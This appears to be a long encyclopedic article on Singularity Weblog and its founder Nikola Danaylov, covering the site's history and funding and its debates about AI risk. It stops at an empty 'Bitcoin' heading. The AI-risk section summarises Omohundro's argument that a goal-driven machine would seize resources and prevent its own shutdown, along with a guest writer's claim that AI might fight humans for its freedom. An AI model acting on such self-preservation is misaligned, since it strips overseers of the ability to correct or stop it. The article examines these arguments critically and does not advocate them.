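# Singularity Weblog: its founding, editorial line and coverage of AI

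## How the blog was founded, filled and paid for

Singularity Weblog is an independent website about artificial intelligence (AI), robotics, longevity and how new technology may affect the human species. Nikola Danaylov, a Bulgarian-born political science graduate in Toronto, started it in 2009 under the pen name Socrates and still runs it. The site carries his essays, guest articles, other people's films and talks, and an interview podcast now called Singularity.FM.

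The blog's name refers to the technological singularity, a supposed future point at which machines smarter than humans make change too fast or too strange to foresee. The site has also long covered transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, disease and limited intelligence. The two ideas are often linked, but a person can want a much longer life without expecting superhuman machines, or expect such machines and dread them.

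### Sixteen definitions and a blank

"Singularity" has no settled definition. Danaylov's *17 Definitions of the Technological Singularity* (2012) lists sixteen in roughly chronological order and leaves the seventeenth for the reader to write. The earliest dates from 1847, when an editor named R. Thornton worried that a new mechanical calculator would stop schoolchildren from thinking, and that better machines might one day repair their own defects and produce ideas beyond human understanding.

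Three of the later versions matter most. The mathematician I.J. Good never used the word "singularity", but he described an "intelligence explosion". Because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine that surpassed people at all such work could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, introduced the term in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. He argued that once minds greater than ours exist, our models of the future stop working, much as nobody can see into a black hole. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who made the idea popular, used the term more loosely for a period of technological change so rapid that it permanently transforms human life, including death.

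These definitions do not fit together well. Danaylov reported the complaint of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2007 sorted the definitions into three schools (accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion) and argued that many of them contradict one another. Kurzweil extrapolates present progress past the arrival of superhuman intelligence, which is impossible if Vinge is right. The entry on LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded, also gives a range of meanings, from a period of rapid change to the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. Vinge's slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* (2005) describe the transition simply as the development of creativity and intellect beyond those of present-day humans, and leave its exact form open.

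Danaylov preferred Vinge's version, which Good inspired, because it keeps both the self-improving machine and the break in what anyone can predict. He then conceded that nobody knows what the singularity is or will be, so people use the term "to show (or hide) our own ignorance". The admission is odd from someone who had put the word in his website's name, but it is fair and fits the way he had presented the site from the start.

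### The founding

The blog grew out of Danaylov's master's degree in political science at York University in Toronto, where he became interested in the singularity and wrote "Hacking Destiny: Critical Security at the Intersection of Human and Machine ...". Critical security studies is a branch of international relations that examines whose safety counts and who gets to name the threats. His biography on the crowdfunding site Indiegogo calls the work a research paper, while the current About page of Singularity Weblog calls it a thesis.

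In *Why I Call Myself Socrates* (2015), he recalled that he could not find a job after the degree, and he attributed both his unemployment and the blog to his stubborn temperament. In *Singularity 1on1 Launches Crowd-Funding Campaign* (2012), he thanked the novelist Cory Doctorow and Keith Kleiner, founder of the news site Singularity Hub, for inspiring him to begin blogging and podcasting.

The first post, *Welcome to Singularity Blog* (Socrates, 2009), is dated 21 October 2009. It begins by asking "Will technology replace biology?" and ends with "Will we survive our technology?" In it, Socrates promised a journal of his thoughts on news, issues and people connected with the singularity. He said he would give opinions without claiming they were superior, and that the blog's value might lie more in its questions than in its answers. He wanted the blog to host a "Singularity Symposium" that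 anyone could join.

Singularity Symposium was also the name of a companion website. In *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot* (2012), a notice about an interview he had given, Danaylov listed it with the blog and the podcast as one of three sites he had started. The name "Singularity Blog" did not last, and by 31 December 2009 he was already using "Singularity Weblog".

That New Year's Eve post makes the founding date less certain. Socrates (2009) thanked his subscribers and said the blog was only a bit more than a month old, which would put its beginning in the second half of November. But the welcome post was already ten weeks old by then. Perhaps he wrote loosely, or perhaps the blog stood nearly empty until November, but there is no firm evidence for either explanation. The October date is better supported only because it appears on the welcome post itself.

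The same post listed the most-read articles of those first weeks. Two parts of "Dawn of the Kill-Bots", a series about armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, ranked first and fifth. A piece on mind reading and neuromarketing came third, and "Do you want to live forever?" came fourth.

Danaylov has said that he did not deliberately choose his pen name, Socrates. People had called him a contrarian, a misfit and a stubborn mule for as long as he could remember, and Socrates was the only person he knew of who fit nearly all of those descriptions. Another reason was that Danaylov saw himself as living like Socrates, who, unlike the sophists, refused to sell wisdom and relied on the generosity of his followers. Danaylov (2010) made the comparison early on in *If Socrates Were A Blogger*, which asked whether the philosopher would fare any better online than he had in Athens and suggested that people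 who expose the ignorance of others should expect to suffer for it.

Danaylov also used his terms loosely in his first year. "Singularitarian" usually means someone who expects the singularity and wants to bring it about or steer it. In January 2010 he published a list of the top ten singularitarians of all time that included Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who murdered three people in a campaign against technological progress. Danaylov reasoned that Kaczynski qualified because he believed in the singularity enough to try to prevent it. The list also traced Vinge's coinage to the novel *Marooned in Realtime*, while the definitions post two years later traced it to the *Omni* article. Danaylov called himself a singularitarian in his 2012 fundraising biography, but the label was an open question by the time of *Her-An Visits Nikola Danaylov and Records A Unique Interview* (2017), in which the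 Turkish hosts asked whether he was a singularitarian, a transhumanist or a seeker of truth.

### What went on the page

The blog published half a dozen kinds of posts. Danaylov wrote the essays himself. In "The Importance of Doubt, Asking Questions and Not Knowing" (January 2012), he argued that discomfort with not knowing drives people to false certainty, and used religion as his main example. He then said he did not know whether the singularity would happen or how to turn the blog into an honest and profitable business.

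Guest posts are articles by anyone else. The regular guest writers in the early years were Nikki Olson, Matt Swayne, Kieran Griffith and someone who signed as Singularity Utopia. In *Singularity Defined and Refined*, Singularity Utopia (2013) joined the dispute over definitions and argued that words are inventions, which their users may improve like any other. The same writer later attacked Stephen Hawking's warnings about AI. Other guests each wrote about a single subject. Steve Morris explained why people fear transhumanism, and the novelist Tracy Atkins wondered about an AI that would take no interest in humans.

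Much of the rest was other people's work, which Danaylov embedded with a short introduction. He reposted talks and documentaries, such as an Oxford debate between the gerontologist Aubrey de Grey and Colin Blakemore on whether medicine should try to defeat ageing entirely. He also liked to post short science fiction films. A typical example is *Sight*, a film of a few minutes by Eran May-raz and Daniel Lazo about augmented reality and life run as a game. News items were rarer. One from April 2012 reported that Peter Diamandis, James Cameron and several billionaires were backing a company to mine asteroids.

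Interview posts follow a fixed pattern of an introduction, a list of topics, the recording and often an appeal for donations. The introductions can be frank. In the one for his interview with the futurist Jamais Cascio, Danaylov admitted that he had meant to cover war, global warming and ethics but got caught up in the singularity and spent most of the time on it.

The proportions have changed a great deal. Singularity Weblog publishes an index of its posts for AI assistants to use. The table gives a rough count from the 10 July 2026 version, comparing 95 consecutive posts, from 19 January to 26 October 2012, with the 50 newest, all classified by title and description.

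| Kind of post | January to October 2012 (95 posts) | Newest 50, to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Essays and guest posts | 17 (18%) | 30 (60%) |
| Interviews by Danaylov | 31 (33%) | 13 (26%) |
| Reposted talks, documentaries and clips | 21 (22%) | 0 |
| Short films | 15 (16%) | 0 |
| News items | 1 (1%) | 0 |
| Notices, and Danaylov's own talks and appearances | 10 (11%) | 7 (14%) |

Some of the classifications are judgment calls. A spoof TED talk made to promote the film *Prometheus* counts here as a short film, and an IBM video marking fifteen years since its chess computer beat Garry Kasparov counts as a clip, though it could also count as news. Classifying such cases differently would not change the result. In 2012, more than a third of the posts were films and videos made by other people. The newest 50 posts include none, and 28 of their 30 written pieces appear to be Danaylov's own.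 The exceptions are an essay by James W. Clement on AI and human agency and Julie Danaylov's reflections on a live event. The blog used to be partly a place to share other people's work, and is now mostly one person's essays and interviews. It also publishes less often. The 95 posts from 2012 span nine months, while the newest 50 go back past January 2025.

The total size of the archive is harder to establish. In August 2016 Danaylov wrote that he had published about 1,000 articles and produced 200 podcast episodes. A month later ArnoldIT's *Singularity 1on1* (2016) gave over 900 articles and more than 190 interviews. It is hardly an independent check, since the search consultant Stephen E. Arnold, who wrote it, had been a guest on the podcast and repeated much of Danaylov's own description of the site. The index lists about 450 posts, including interviews, between January 2012 and August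 2016. If the figure of 1,000 is right, Danaylov must have published some 550 in the first 27 months, or 20 a month, more than twice the later rate. That is possible, as a radio host described him in 2012 as reporting daily. The index also omits some posts that are still online. The claim of "over 1,000 articles" is easier to believe today, because the index lists about 680 posts since January 2012, which leaves only about 320 for the early years.

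### Who paid

For a long time, almost nobody paid for the blog. In *To Have Ads or Not To Have Ads* (2012), Danaylov told his readers that he hated advertisements but showed them because Google's AdSense programme brought in about $100 a month. Donations came to about $50 a month, apart from one anonymous gift of $2,500 for recording equipment. He had just taken a course on raising advertising revenue, but concluded that even five or ten times the income would not support the blog, and that the annoyance to readers probably outweighed his earnings. He asked readers whether to drop the advertisements, and warned that without a working business model he would eventually have to find another occupation.

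That September, Danaylov asked for $30,000 on Indiegogo to produce the next 30 episodes of the podcast. This equalled nearly seventeen years of income at the rate he had reported in March. The money was for equipment, hosting and above all travel, because he found that meeting people at conferences was the best way to get interviews. He had more than 100,000 views on YouTube, 260,000 audio downloads and 2,000 subscribers. On 26 October he announced that the campaign had missed its target, but he took comfort in the warm messages he had received.

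The second appeal, in August 2016, was larger and more desperate. Danaylov claimed four million views and an audience of well over 100,000 people a month, and said that success had made the podcast too expensive for him to sustain alone. If he raised less than $50,000, he said, there was a good chance that he would stop blogging and podcasting altogether. With $50,000 he would continue in audio only, and with $100,000 he would keep filming interviews in person. At $200,000 he would release 250 hours of past video under a Creative Commons licence, free to reuse, and at $300,000 he would do the same with every future episode. The index has no post announcing the result, though he had written one when the 2012 appeal failed. He did not stop, and the filmed interviews also continued.

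What he sells seems to have changed since then. He published a book, *Conversations with the Future: 21 Visions for the 21st Century*, and in May 2017 he was a keynote speaker at a business conference in Madrid, as he mentioned in *We're All Truck Drivers Now* (2017). On the About page of Singularity Weblog, he now offers keynote speeches, "storytelling collaborations" and strategic consulting. In the summer of 2026 he and Thomas Hamelryck were also selling a course of eight live lectures on machine learning and the singularity for €100. Danaylov has not published what he earns from any of this, so it is unclear how much it supports the site.

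The early years suggest that the blog's closeness to the people it covered was a greater risk to the writing than the money itself. Within about a month in 2012, the blog ran a giveaway of Kurzweil's new book, had him as a podcast guest and, in *Ray Aubrey Natasha Support Singularity 1 on 1* (2012), listed him among the well-known names endorsing its fundraiser. De Grey and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More, whom the site also covered, endorsed it too. Tracy Atkins gave five copies of a forthcoming novel as rewards for $100 donors, and soon afterwards appeared on the site as a guest writer and in an interview about that novel. The campaign post openly acknowledged the gift, and five paperbacks were unlikely to have much influence. Still, the people an independent interviewer most needed to question critically were also helping him raise money.

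Danaylov did, however, criticise Singularity University, the Silicon Valley training organisation that Kurzweil and Diamandis co-founded. He attended its summer programme in 2011 on a full scholarship and thanked it warmly in 2012, but in 2015 he published a talk attacking it under the title "The Emperor Has No Clothes".

His public statements about money do not fully match the blog's history. On the About page he describes all his work as a gift to the public, "ad-free and sponsor-free". In his essay on the pen name, as revised in 2024, Danaylov writes that he has failed or refused to earn money from the blog through advertising, sponsors, paywalls or teaching fees, and that he has turned down several sponsorships and offers to buy it. The AdSense banners of 2012 contradict the claim about advertising, at least for the early years, and the €100 lectures have since made the claim about teaching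 fees out of date. His own word is the only evidence that he refused sponsors, though nothing in the index looks like a sponsored series.

The blog's disclosures are modest. The About page thanks a friend at a firm named Mazepress for supporting the website, and the footer links to a separate disclosure page. Danaylov's own work as a speaker is probably a bigger influence on the site today than any sponsor or donor. The newest posts in the Singularity Weblog index include a reel advertising him as a speaker, an essay "from a working futurist" on how to tell good futurist keynote speakers from bad ones, and another warning executives against hiring a futurist to do their thinking for them. The advice may be sound, but Danaylov works in the market he is describing, and a reader who arrives from a search engine could take a while to notice.

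## How the blog argued about the dangers of AI, 2009 to 2016

In *Worrying about Artificial Intelligence*, a January 2015 post, Danaylov wrote that the Canadian broadcaster CBC was one of many outlets running prime-time stories on the fear of AI. By then, his own site had been publishing arguments about AI risk for five years. AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI will cause great harm, up to human extinction, through its own aims or through misuse.

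### Armed robots in Iraq and Afghanistan

The blog's argument began with weapons that already existed. In *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, a five-part series posted between 16 and 20 December 2009, Danaylov (2009) proposed that the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan might go down in history as the period when machines started making "increasingly autonomous decisions about killing human beings". He expected armies to adopt robots for the same reasons as factories: lower cost, higher precision, no pensions and no disobedience. He thought politicians would also favour robots because fewer of their own soldiers would die. He suggested that the two wars might even be the prelude to a war between people and robots.

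Danaylov's first piece of evidence was the Predator drone. In November 2001, missiles from a CIA Predator killed Mohammed Atef, al-Qaeda's military chief, in what Danaylov called the first officially reported deliberate killing by a robot. He then counted ground robots from two makers in two war zones. iRobot's machines rose from about a dozen in 2003 to more than 1,500 by 2008, and Foster-Miller's from 162 in 2004 to over 5,500, though he marked the last figure as debated. The defence analyst Peter W. Singer (2009) gave a higher total of roughly 12,000 ground robots in *In the Loop?*, but he was counting the whole US inventory.

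Nearly all of these robots disarmed bombs or scouted. The armed model, SWORDS, cost about $200,000 and could carry a machine gun or a grenade launcher. A soldier steered it with a laptop and a joystick, and Danaylov acknowledged that it could not fire without that soldier's instruction. Foster-Miller said that three of them were in Iraq. The evidence that machines already decided whom to kill therefore consisted of three remote-controlled guns on tracks and some remotely piloted drones. Danaylov relied on Pentagon plans to support the phrase "increasingly autonomous". Gordon Johnson of the Joint Forces Command thought robots could carry out many infantry missions by 2015, but no robot infantry existed by then.

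The fourth part, on whether robots can commit war crimes, is the best of the series. Danaylov contrasted two legal opinions. Johnson reported that, according to the lawyers, nothing prohibited robots from making life-or-death decisions. Chris Elliot, a barrister and engineer, held that any weapon that could not tell civilians from soldiers was illegal, so an autonomous robot would first have to pass a "military Turing test". In Alan Turing's original test, a questioner tries to tell a computer's typed answers from a person's. In Elliot's version, the robot must choose legitimate targets at least as well as a human soldier. Ronald Arkin, a robotics researcher at Georgia Tech, thought robots might do better than human soldiers, since they feel no fear or battle fatigue and have no urge to save themselves.

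Danaylov countered this optimism with a list of recent failures. US forces had shot down one of their own armed Reaper drones over Afghanistan after its operators lost control. Iraqi insurgents had used $26 software to watch unencrypted drone video. An army official had said that the gun on a SWORDS robot moved when it should not have, but Foster-Miller denied this. Danaylov printed both accounts without deciding between them.

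He never quite answered his own question, though. He said that a robot need not be conscious for the issue of war crimes to arise, then turned to whether robots would be reliable enough to obey the laws of war. He did not discuss whether the operator, the commander, the programmer or nobody would be guilty when a robot shelled a school bus.

In the last part, Danaylov connected this to the singularity. He wrote that armed robots alone could not threaten the species, but that increasingly well-armed machines might one day have the capability to destroy it, "if not (yet) the intent". He gave as much space to wars among humans, between transhumanists and opponents of technology. He acknowledged that he made no policy recommendations. More importantly, he did not explain where a machine's hostile intent would come from, and in 2014 the site's writers were still arguing without addressing that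 question.

### Ten reasons for fear and ten against

Danaylov's paired lists of 2012 were broader and much lighter in tone. *Top 10 Reasons We Should Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012), published in May, collected what he believed were the most popular fears. *Top 10 Reasons We Should NOT Fear The Singularity* (Danaylov, 2012) replied in August with ten hopes, most of which mirror the fear with the same number on the first list.

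| No. | Reason to fear | Where the danger lies | Reason not to fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Extinction | AI, but also nanotechnology, home-made weapons, genetic engineering and physics experiments | Immortality |
| 2 | Slavery | AI | Freedom from biological limits |
| 3 | World War III | AI, or people fighting one another | Utopia |
| 4 | Economic collapse | Robots that take jobs, leaving nobody able to buy goods | Abundance, peace and prosperity |
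| 5 | "Big Brother AI", which controls everyone for their own good | AI | Environmental sustainability |
| 6 | Alienation and loss of humanity | Merging people with machines | The end of capitalism and alienated labour |
| 7 | Environmental catastrophe | Mass production and indifference to nature | Space and time travel |
| 8 | Loss of history and knowledge | Digital storage | Preserving history |
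| 9 | All matter turned into computers | Uploaded or superhuman minds | The same |
| 10 | Fear of change | Human psychology | Embracing change |

Only the entries on slavery and Big Brother AI are wholly about AI. Those on extinction and world war are partly about it, and the ninth may be too. The rest concern automation, human enhancement, industry, record-keeping and temperament. AI is hardly a subject in the hopeful list, where it appears as the unlimited intelligence that supplies everything else.

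There was a respectable case for listing AI alongside other dangers. The LessWrong post *Against "AI risk"* asked why that community worried so much about runaway AI and so much less about biotechnology, nanotechnology and highly destructive war. But a reader of Danaylov's lists could not tell a likely danger from a far-fetched one, since a single entry covered both hostile AI and a black hole from the Large Hadron Collider.

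Danaylov's reasons for hope also do not address his reasons for fear. Immortality would be a wonderful thing to gain from superhuman machines, but its appeal is no reason to think they would spare us. The ninth entry in both lists describes, in nearly the same words, a future in which minds dismantle every planet in the solar system to build one vast computer around the sun. Danaylov did not explain how this could be a reason for both fear and hope.

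Danaylov ended the second list by calling many of the fears legitimate and comparing the singularity to flying, which is dangerous mainly for the ignorant and unprepared. Aviation became safe, however, because investigators could study each crash and engineers could correct the next aircraft. Nobody would be left to do that after an extinction. Danaylov reissued both lists as infographics in 2015, and Socrates (2015) described the hopeful one as one of the most popular posts in the site's history.

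### The quarrel over Hawking

In *AI Risk Analysts are the Biggest Risk*, published on 27 March 2014, Singularity Utopia (2014), one of the site's regular guest writers, argued that people who warn about AI are more dangerous than AI itself. Singularity Utopia saw no rational reason to expect harm from AI and therefore considered the fear of it a form of xenophobia. Frightened people would try to shackle AI, as Martin Rees of the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had proposed with his "idiot savants", machines clever enough to help us but not to overthrow us. Singularity Utopia equated this with slavery and argued that it would lead to war, as slavery had in the United States in 1861. Shackling AI would also delay superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Until superintelligence arrived, the article argued, people would keep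 fighting over scarce goods, and old age would keep killing some 36 million of them a year.

Parts of this argument have some merit. Fear of an outcome can help bring it about, and delaying AI would mean more deaths if AI would really cure ageing. But those deaths can be weighed against the risk of extinction, a comparison Singularity Utopia avoided only by putting the risk at zero. About 7.2 billion people were alive in 2014, and 36 million deaths from a year's delay would amount to half of one per cent of that population. If the delay cut the chance of human extinction by more than half a percentage point, it would on average save more lives than were lost, even without counting future generations.

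Five weeks later the writer had a more prominent person to criticize, the physicist Stephen Hawking. Hawking wrote *Stephen Hawking: 'Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence'* (2014) for *The Independent* with the AI researcher Stuart Russell and the physicists Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction might be our worst mistake in history. The short-term effect of AI, they wrote, depends on who controls it, and the long-term effect on "whether it can be controlled at all" (quoted in UPI's *Stephen Hawking*, 2014). They complained that few people outside a handful of non-profit institutes were doing serious research on the question.

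Singularity Utopia replied on 10 May with *The Hawking Fallacy*, which took up the comparison Hawking and his colleagues had made between AI and the arrival of a superior alien civilisation. Singularity Utopia argued that aliens capable of interstellar travel could print their food, build their own robots and mine asteroids, so they would not need human slaves or the Earth's resources. In this view, the same would be true of an AI able to design weapons beyond our understanding, because the asteroid belt alone could support ten quadrillion people. Singularity Utopia reasoned that advanced minds are logical and that destroying humanity would be illogical, so every fear of AI deserved the name "Hawking Fallacy". The post also included a prediction that everything would be free and all disease cured by 2045.

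Michelle Cameron, an English teacher in Spain who called herself a singularitarian, replied nine days later. In *The Hawking Fallacy Argued, A Personal Opinion*, Cameron (2014) found the idea of a benevolent superintelligence appealing but pointed out that hoping for it does not change what may happen. She thought the label spiteful. She noted that Hawking had given a speech predicting that our AI children would colonise the galaxy, which is hard to reconcile with a phobia. She took his warning to be about a society that talked too little about the ethics of creating AI while armies and financial firms paid for the research.

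Cameron's central point is right and is enough to refute a claim of certainty, but she engaged less with the argument itself. She did not address the claim about abundance, and her preferred future, in which people gradually merge with AI and so have no separate machine to fear, is also a hope. She wrote mostly about who builds AI and why, which is the short-term half of what Hawking and his colleagues had said.

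### Abundance, intelligence and aims

Singularity Utopia needed two things to be true: that plenty removes the motive for conflict, and that greater intelligence brings good aims.

In February 2014, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, project manager of the Cambridge centre, had pointed Singularity Utopia to an answer to the first argument. Singularity Utopia had emailed the centre a long list of objections, and he wrote back that the staff were too busy to reply properly but recommended some reading, including *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that the computer scientist Steve Omohundro had put online in 2007. Singularity Utopia printed the full email at the foot of the March essay but did not address Omohundro's argument there or in the attack on Hawking.

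Omohundro started with a machine that chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal, which can be as harmless as winning at chess. More computing power would help the machine play better, and more energy and materials would provide more computing power, so acquiring them is useful for chess, as it is for almost any other goal. The machine also has reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, since it cannot win games once it is off. Danaylov had left out this source of conflict in 2009, and it does not require hatred or greed.

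Abundant resources do not solve the problem, because whether there is enough depends on how much somebody wants. An AI whose goal has no upper limit could use up the asteroid belt and the Earth as well. It would start with the Earth, since a machine built here has to use local resources before it can mine anything in space. The ninth entry of Danaylov's lists had already given the blog's readers an example, in which the builders of the great computer use up every planet. Singularity Utopia had also conceded that AI might fight humans for its freedom. That conflict would not be over resources, and it would arise whenever people obstructed a machine's goal.

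Omohundro's argument applies only to machines that pursue a goal consistently and far into the future, which not every AI has to do. It is much weaker if the goal is modest or includes human welfare, or if the machine would lose a lot by fighting. The argument shows that a machine could do great harm without malice, but it doesn't include an estimate of how likely that is.

In an email to Cambridge, Singularity Utopia discussed a well-known thought experiment about a machine that turns everything within reach into paper clips. Singularity Utopia argued that any intelligent being can see that endless paper clips are idiotic. But they are idiotic to people because people want other things. A machine can use logic to work out which actions lead to more paper clips, but logic alone doesn't imply that it should make fewer.

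Philosophers disagree about whether greater intelligence brings better values. In April 2010, Danaylov had published *Philosopher David Chalmers on the Singularity*, a post that embedded a talk by Chalmers and linked to the full paper. In the paper, Chalmers distinguishes David Hume's tradition, in which intelligence and values are independent, from Immanuel Kant's, in which a fully rational being would also be moral. If the Kantian view is correct, Singularity Utopia may have been right about superintelligence. But nobody can declare the risk to be zero without knowing that the view is correct, and Singularity Utopia's essays contain no argument for it. They contain some evidence against it, since Singularity Utopia explained a great physicist's supposed error by saying that brilliant people can be idiots outside their own field.

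Writers outside the blog made better sceptical arguments. The roboticist Alan Winfield (2014), in *We should not be privileging the singularity hypothesis*, compared worry about the singularity to worry about faster-than-light travel. He argued that once somebody has described enough nightmares, an unsupported possibility starts to draw attention away from climate change and bioterrorism. This argument does not assume that machines will be kind. J. Mark Bishop, in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*, judged Hawking right about the danger of autonomous machines and wrong about the singularity. That position is close to the more sober half of *Dawn of the Kill-Bots*, but nobody in the blog's dispute took it up.

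### Later guest posts and a survey

The guest posts that followed were calmer. *How Humanity Might Co-Exist with Artificial Superintelligence* (AuthorX1, 2015) set out four ways people might survive: we might give the machine compatible values that never drift, we might keep it under permanent control, it might need us, or some mixture of these. AuthorX1, a former director of systems engineering, spent most of the article on the third. A superintelligence that developed a hidden fault would need to restore itself from an earlier copy, but if the fault had grown slowly, all its copies might carry it. It could then recalibrate itself using humans as a reference, because their minds evolved separately. The idea is ingenious, though AuthorX1 admitted that it was far-fetched, and it is not very comforting, because a machine could keep the reference population small and captive.

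In *The Singularity Must Be Decentralized* (2016), Andy E. Williams disputed the common picture of a single integrated machine that enslaves humanity. Williams started from the claim that conscious machines will have motivations, because they could not function without them. Omohundro's reasoning reaches a similar conclusion without assuming consciousness.

In May 2016 the site ran an article by the technology writer Daniel Faggella (2016), *TechEmergence Surveys Experts on AI Risks*, on a poll of about 30 AI researchers. The largest group (27.27%) named human mismanagement of AI as the greatest risk of the next hundred years, and 21.21% named automation and its economic effects, according to a reprint under the title *Just how scary is Artificial Intelligence?*. The sample was too small to justify such precise percentages, which correspond to nine and seven answers out of 33. A much later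 survey, described in PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, covered 2,778 researchers. Still, Faggella's poll was the only attempt among these posts to find out what a group of specialists thought.

### The interviews and the editing

The podcast, then called Singularity 1 on 1, featured people who knew the subject far better than most of the guest writers. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, took the danger seriously. So did James Barrat, who wrote *Our Final Invention*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who helped set up the Cambridge centre. Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute did too, and said in his May 2014 interview that the future would probably be wonderful if we survived existential risks. The AI entrepreneur Peter Voss expected more intelligence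 to be good for humanity, and discussed with Danaylov whether it can make us more moral. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier rejected the idea of the singularity itself.

The site was small but published a wide range of views. Danaylov let one guest call Stephen Hawking paranoid, and nine days later he let another guest object. Readers in May 2014 could follow a real disagreement there, while much of the press was illustrating Hawking's warning with the *Terminator* films.

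The site had no one to make the two sides address each other's arguments. Danaylov did not note that "everything will be free by year 2045" was a guess, and Singularity Utopia's essay ended with a reading list that went unanswered. Technical writers were available. Four days after Cameron's reply, the neuroscientist Danko Nikolić contributed a guest post arguing that existing AI lacked a whole level of the adaptability that animals have. Four days later, Armstrong's interview covered how anyone could know whether an AI is safe. Either man could have tested Singularity Utopia's claims in a few paragraphs, but no such reply appeared alongside the two essays.

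Danaylov eventually took a side in January 2015, when he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". He reprinted it on the blog without explaining why he had signed it or mentioning the quarrel of the previous spring.

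## How Danaylov's own line changed, from transhumanist manifesto to "technology is not enough"

Four years before he signed the open letter on AI safety, Danaylov published a call for revolution against death. He has never fully retracted it, but over the following decade he wrote less about the potential benefits of technology and more about how people were likely to use it.

### The dilemma and the manifesto

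The change began with *Hamlet's Transhumanist Dilemma* (Socrates, 2010), a poem posted that September. In it, Danaylov rewrote Shakespeare's soliloquy as a choice between running DNA on "ancient biological hardware" and running binary code on a supercomputer. He presented the second option as a way to end sickness, ageing and death, but feared that people might lose whatever makes them human. He could not say what that was, and ended by asking "why am I afraid to lose what I don't know?"

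Danaylov gave his answer eighty days later in *A Transhumanist Manifesto* (Danaylov, 2010), which opens with a line adapted from Rousseau and closes with one adapted from Marx: "we have immortality to gain and only biology to lose". He argued that biology limits how long people live, how much they remember and how fast they learn. Because technological evolution is faster than biological evolution and "better by design", he thought people should take charge of their own evolution. He dismissed the poem's worry by asserting that consciousness depends on intelligence and not on the brain, so a mind could move to other hardware intact. He gave no reasons for this, although his whole plan depends on it. If he was wrong, a digital copy might behave exactly like the original person but feel nothing, and everyone who moved to other hardware would die.

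The manifesto also included conditions. Danaylov wanted equal moral standing for minds made of any material, intelligence that included empathy and humour, and as little suffering as possible, even for less intelligent beings. He granted that speeding up evolution might be humanity's greatest peril as well as its greatest promise. These passages are less prominent than the slogans, but he drew more on them in his later work than on the call to revolt.

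In January 2011 Danaylov added a "personal manifesto", *Why I Am an Optimist* (Socrates, 2011). "I choose to be a deliberate, conscious optimist," he wrote, while accepting that nothing guaranteed a good outcome. To support his optimism, he cited a film by the statistician Hans Rosling on two centuries of rising incomes and life spans, and Moore's law, which he stretched beyond computer chips to claim that things in general were getting better, cheaper and faster. He ended by predicting that a better future will come, but choosing to be optimistic doesn't support that prediction, even if it is a reasonable way to live.

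He reissued the poem and the manifesto in March 2016 with very few changes. *A Transhumanist Manifesto [Redux]* (Socrates, 2016) calls intelligence without emotional intelligence "not just meaningless but dangerous", where the original called it only "meaningless", and adds "perhaps" to the promise to break through time and space. He last edited the page in January 2019, so he may have made either change after 2016.

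### A means and a mirror

Danaylov has used the slogan "technology is not enough" since 2016. It was the title of an essay and of a September post, *Technology is Not Enough* (Danaylov, 2016), about an interview in which he explained why technology is "a magnifying mirror". He developed the argument in a 2019 essay, in a keynote he recorded for a corporate client in 2021, and in *Get Your Why before AI* (Danaylov, 2024).

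Danaylov starts from the Greek roots of "technology", which he translates as discourse about the way people gain things. He concludes that technology is the "how" and cannot supply the "what" or the "why". The etymology proves very little, but the distinction holds without it, because people can find a better way to reach a goal without knowing whether the goal is worth reaching.

Danaylov next compares technology to a mirror that reflects the people who make and use it, and enlarges what it reflects. His AI example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016 and shut down after 16 hours because it had become racist and sexist. His favourite example is plastic, which went from "magic" to "manic" to "monstrous". He wrote that the world makes a million plastic water bottles a minute and recycles at most 9% of them.

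Finally, Danaylov argued in 2024 that technology has taken on the role of religion. People used to justify their actions as God's will, he said, and now they act because "technology wants it". He described Silicon Valley as the new Promised Land and its entrepreneurs as prophets offering abundance and immortality. He had held a similar faith himself in 2011, when he wrote that "It was not God, it was Science that changed the world" and looked to science to help people live forever.

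Some of Danaylov's evidence came from a road trip through California in 2016. Peter Diamandis had claimed that enough capital, technology and the right people could solve humanity's grand challenges. Los Angeles had plenty of all three, and the first thing Danaylov saw there was a homeless camp. In 2021 he added that the United States had two and a half times Canada's death rate from Covid-19. These comparisons show that wealth and technology are not sufficient, but they are much weaker support for his 2019 claim that technology merely reflects our essence and has none of its own. Technology can also do things its users never intended, as when plastic water bottles end up in the sea. Danaylov half admitted this when he wrote that technology has biases of its own and always has unforeseen consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the 2019 claim.

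In the 2021 keynote, Danaylov also made his harshest remark about AI risk. He told his client's staff that people who warn of an existential threat from AI either misunderstand the issue or misrepresent it, because the danger comes from human beings. The remark was surprising because he had signed the 2015 letter. Later in the same talk, he listed an "AI Gigawar" and human extinction among the possible futures.

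Danaylov gradually lost some of his trust in technology's owners, but he remained optimistic about what technology can do. According to the website Mind Matters (2021), his 2017 book still offered several of the hopes from his 2012 list, and in the keynote he still maintained that people can defeat ageing and even death.

In May 2024 he looked back on all this in *Transhumanist Manifestos and Dilemmas* (Danaylov, 2024). After writing the poem, he recalled, he plunged into transhumanism and everything seemed black and white. He now thinks manifestos are often naïve and utopian, "dangerously so", and he worries about people who are ready to use violence to build a new world. He wrote that he was "back to Hamlet" because the dilemma still holds for him. It gives no guidance but is at least honest about that.

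The piece is attractive but slightly evasive. Danaylov criticised manifestos as a genre but did not say whether he still believes the particular claims in his own, such as that a mind can leave the brain or that technology should try to abolish death.

### Bitcoin

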